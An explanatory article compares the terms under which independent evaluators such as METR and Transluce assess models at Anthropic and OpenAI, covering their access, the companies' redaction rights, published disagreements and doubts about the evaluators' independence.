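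Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was receiving "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six people in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

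OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic and with the position of a fact-checker at *The New Yorker*.

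| | New Yorker checker | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Salary from the magazine | None, apart from free use of the models | None, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Access | The writer's material, plus the checker's own research | Similar to an employee's | Selected models and documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who can remove material | The editor | Anthropic, if it is not public | OpenAI, if it is not public; no results on internal-only models may appear |
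| Publishing a disagreement | Not separately | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who decides on release | The editor | Anthropic | OpenAI |

A magazine checker can usually get an error fixed before publication, but readers never learn about the arguments the checker lost. An outside evaluator can tell the public that a company is wrong but cannot stop it from releasing a model.

Transluce has some protection against a one-sided report. It will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings. But OpenAI approves the staff who do the work, and the public will see no results on OpenAI's unreleased models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people at OpenAI for four months and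 a similar right to explain the limits of the work.

These terms are better than the ones evaluators had a few months earlier. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR said that it understood the review to be about confidentiality and that it had changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

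Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's new terms still fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the agreements and considers the four assessors credible.

The first results from Anthropic's arrangement show its value and its limits. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's best estimate was that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. Its staff had spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models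 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. As with a story based on an anonymous source, readers know something is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusion.

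METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In May, METR (2026) had published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, one of the report as METR first received it and one that allowed for expected changes. It recommended the original version to readers. A magazine, by contrast, does not publish its checker's first list of errors.

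The strongest objections to the arrangement appeared before its terms were published. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says outright that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

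METR's published disagreements are evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But evaluators might still give people they know the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous. This is a real concern because METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with no such ties could review the same material and report whether it came to the same conclusion.

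Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could withdraw the invitation. Doing so would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, and for now that is the main deterrent.
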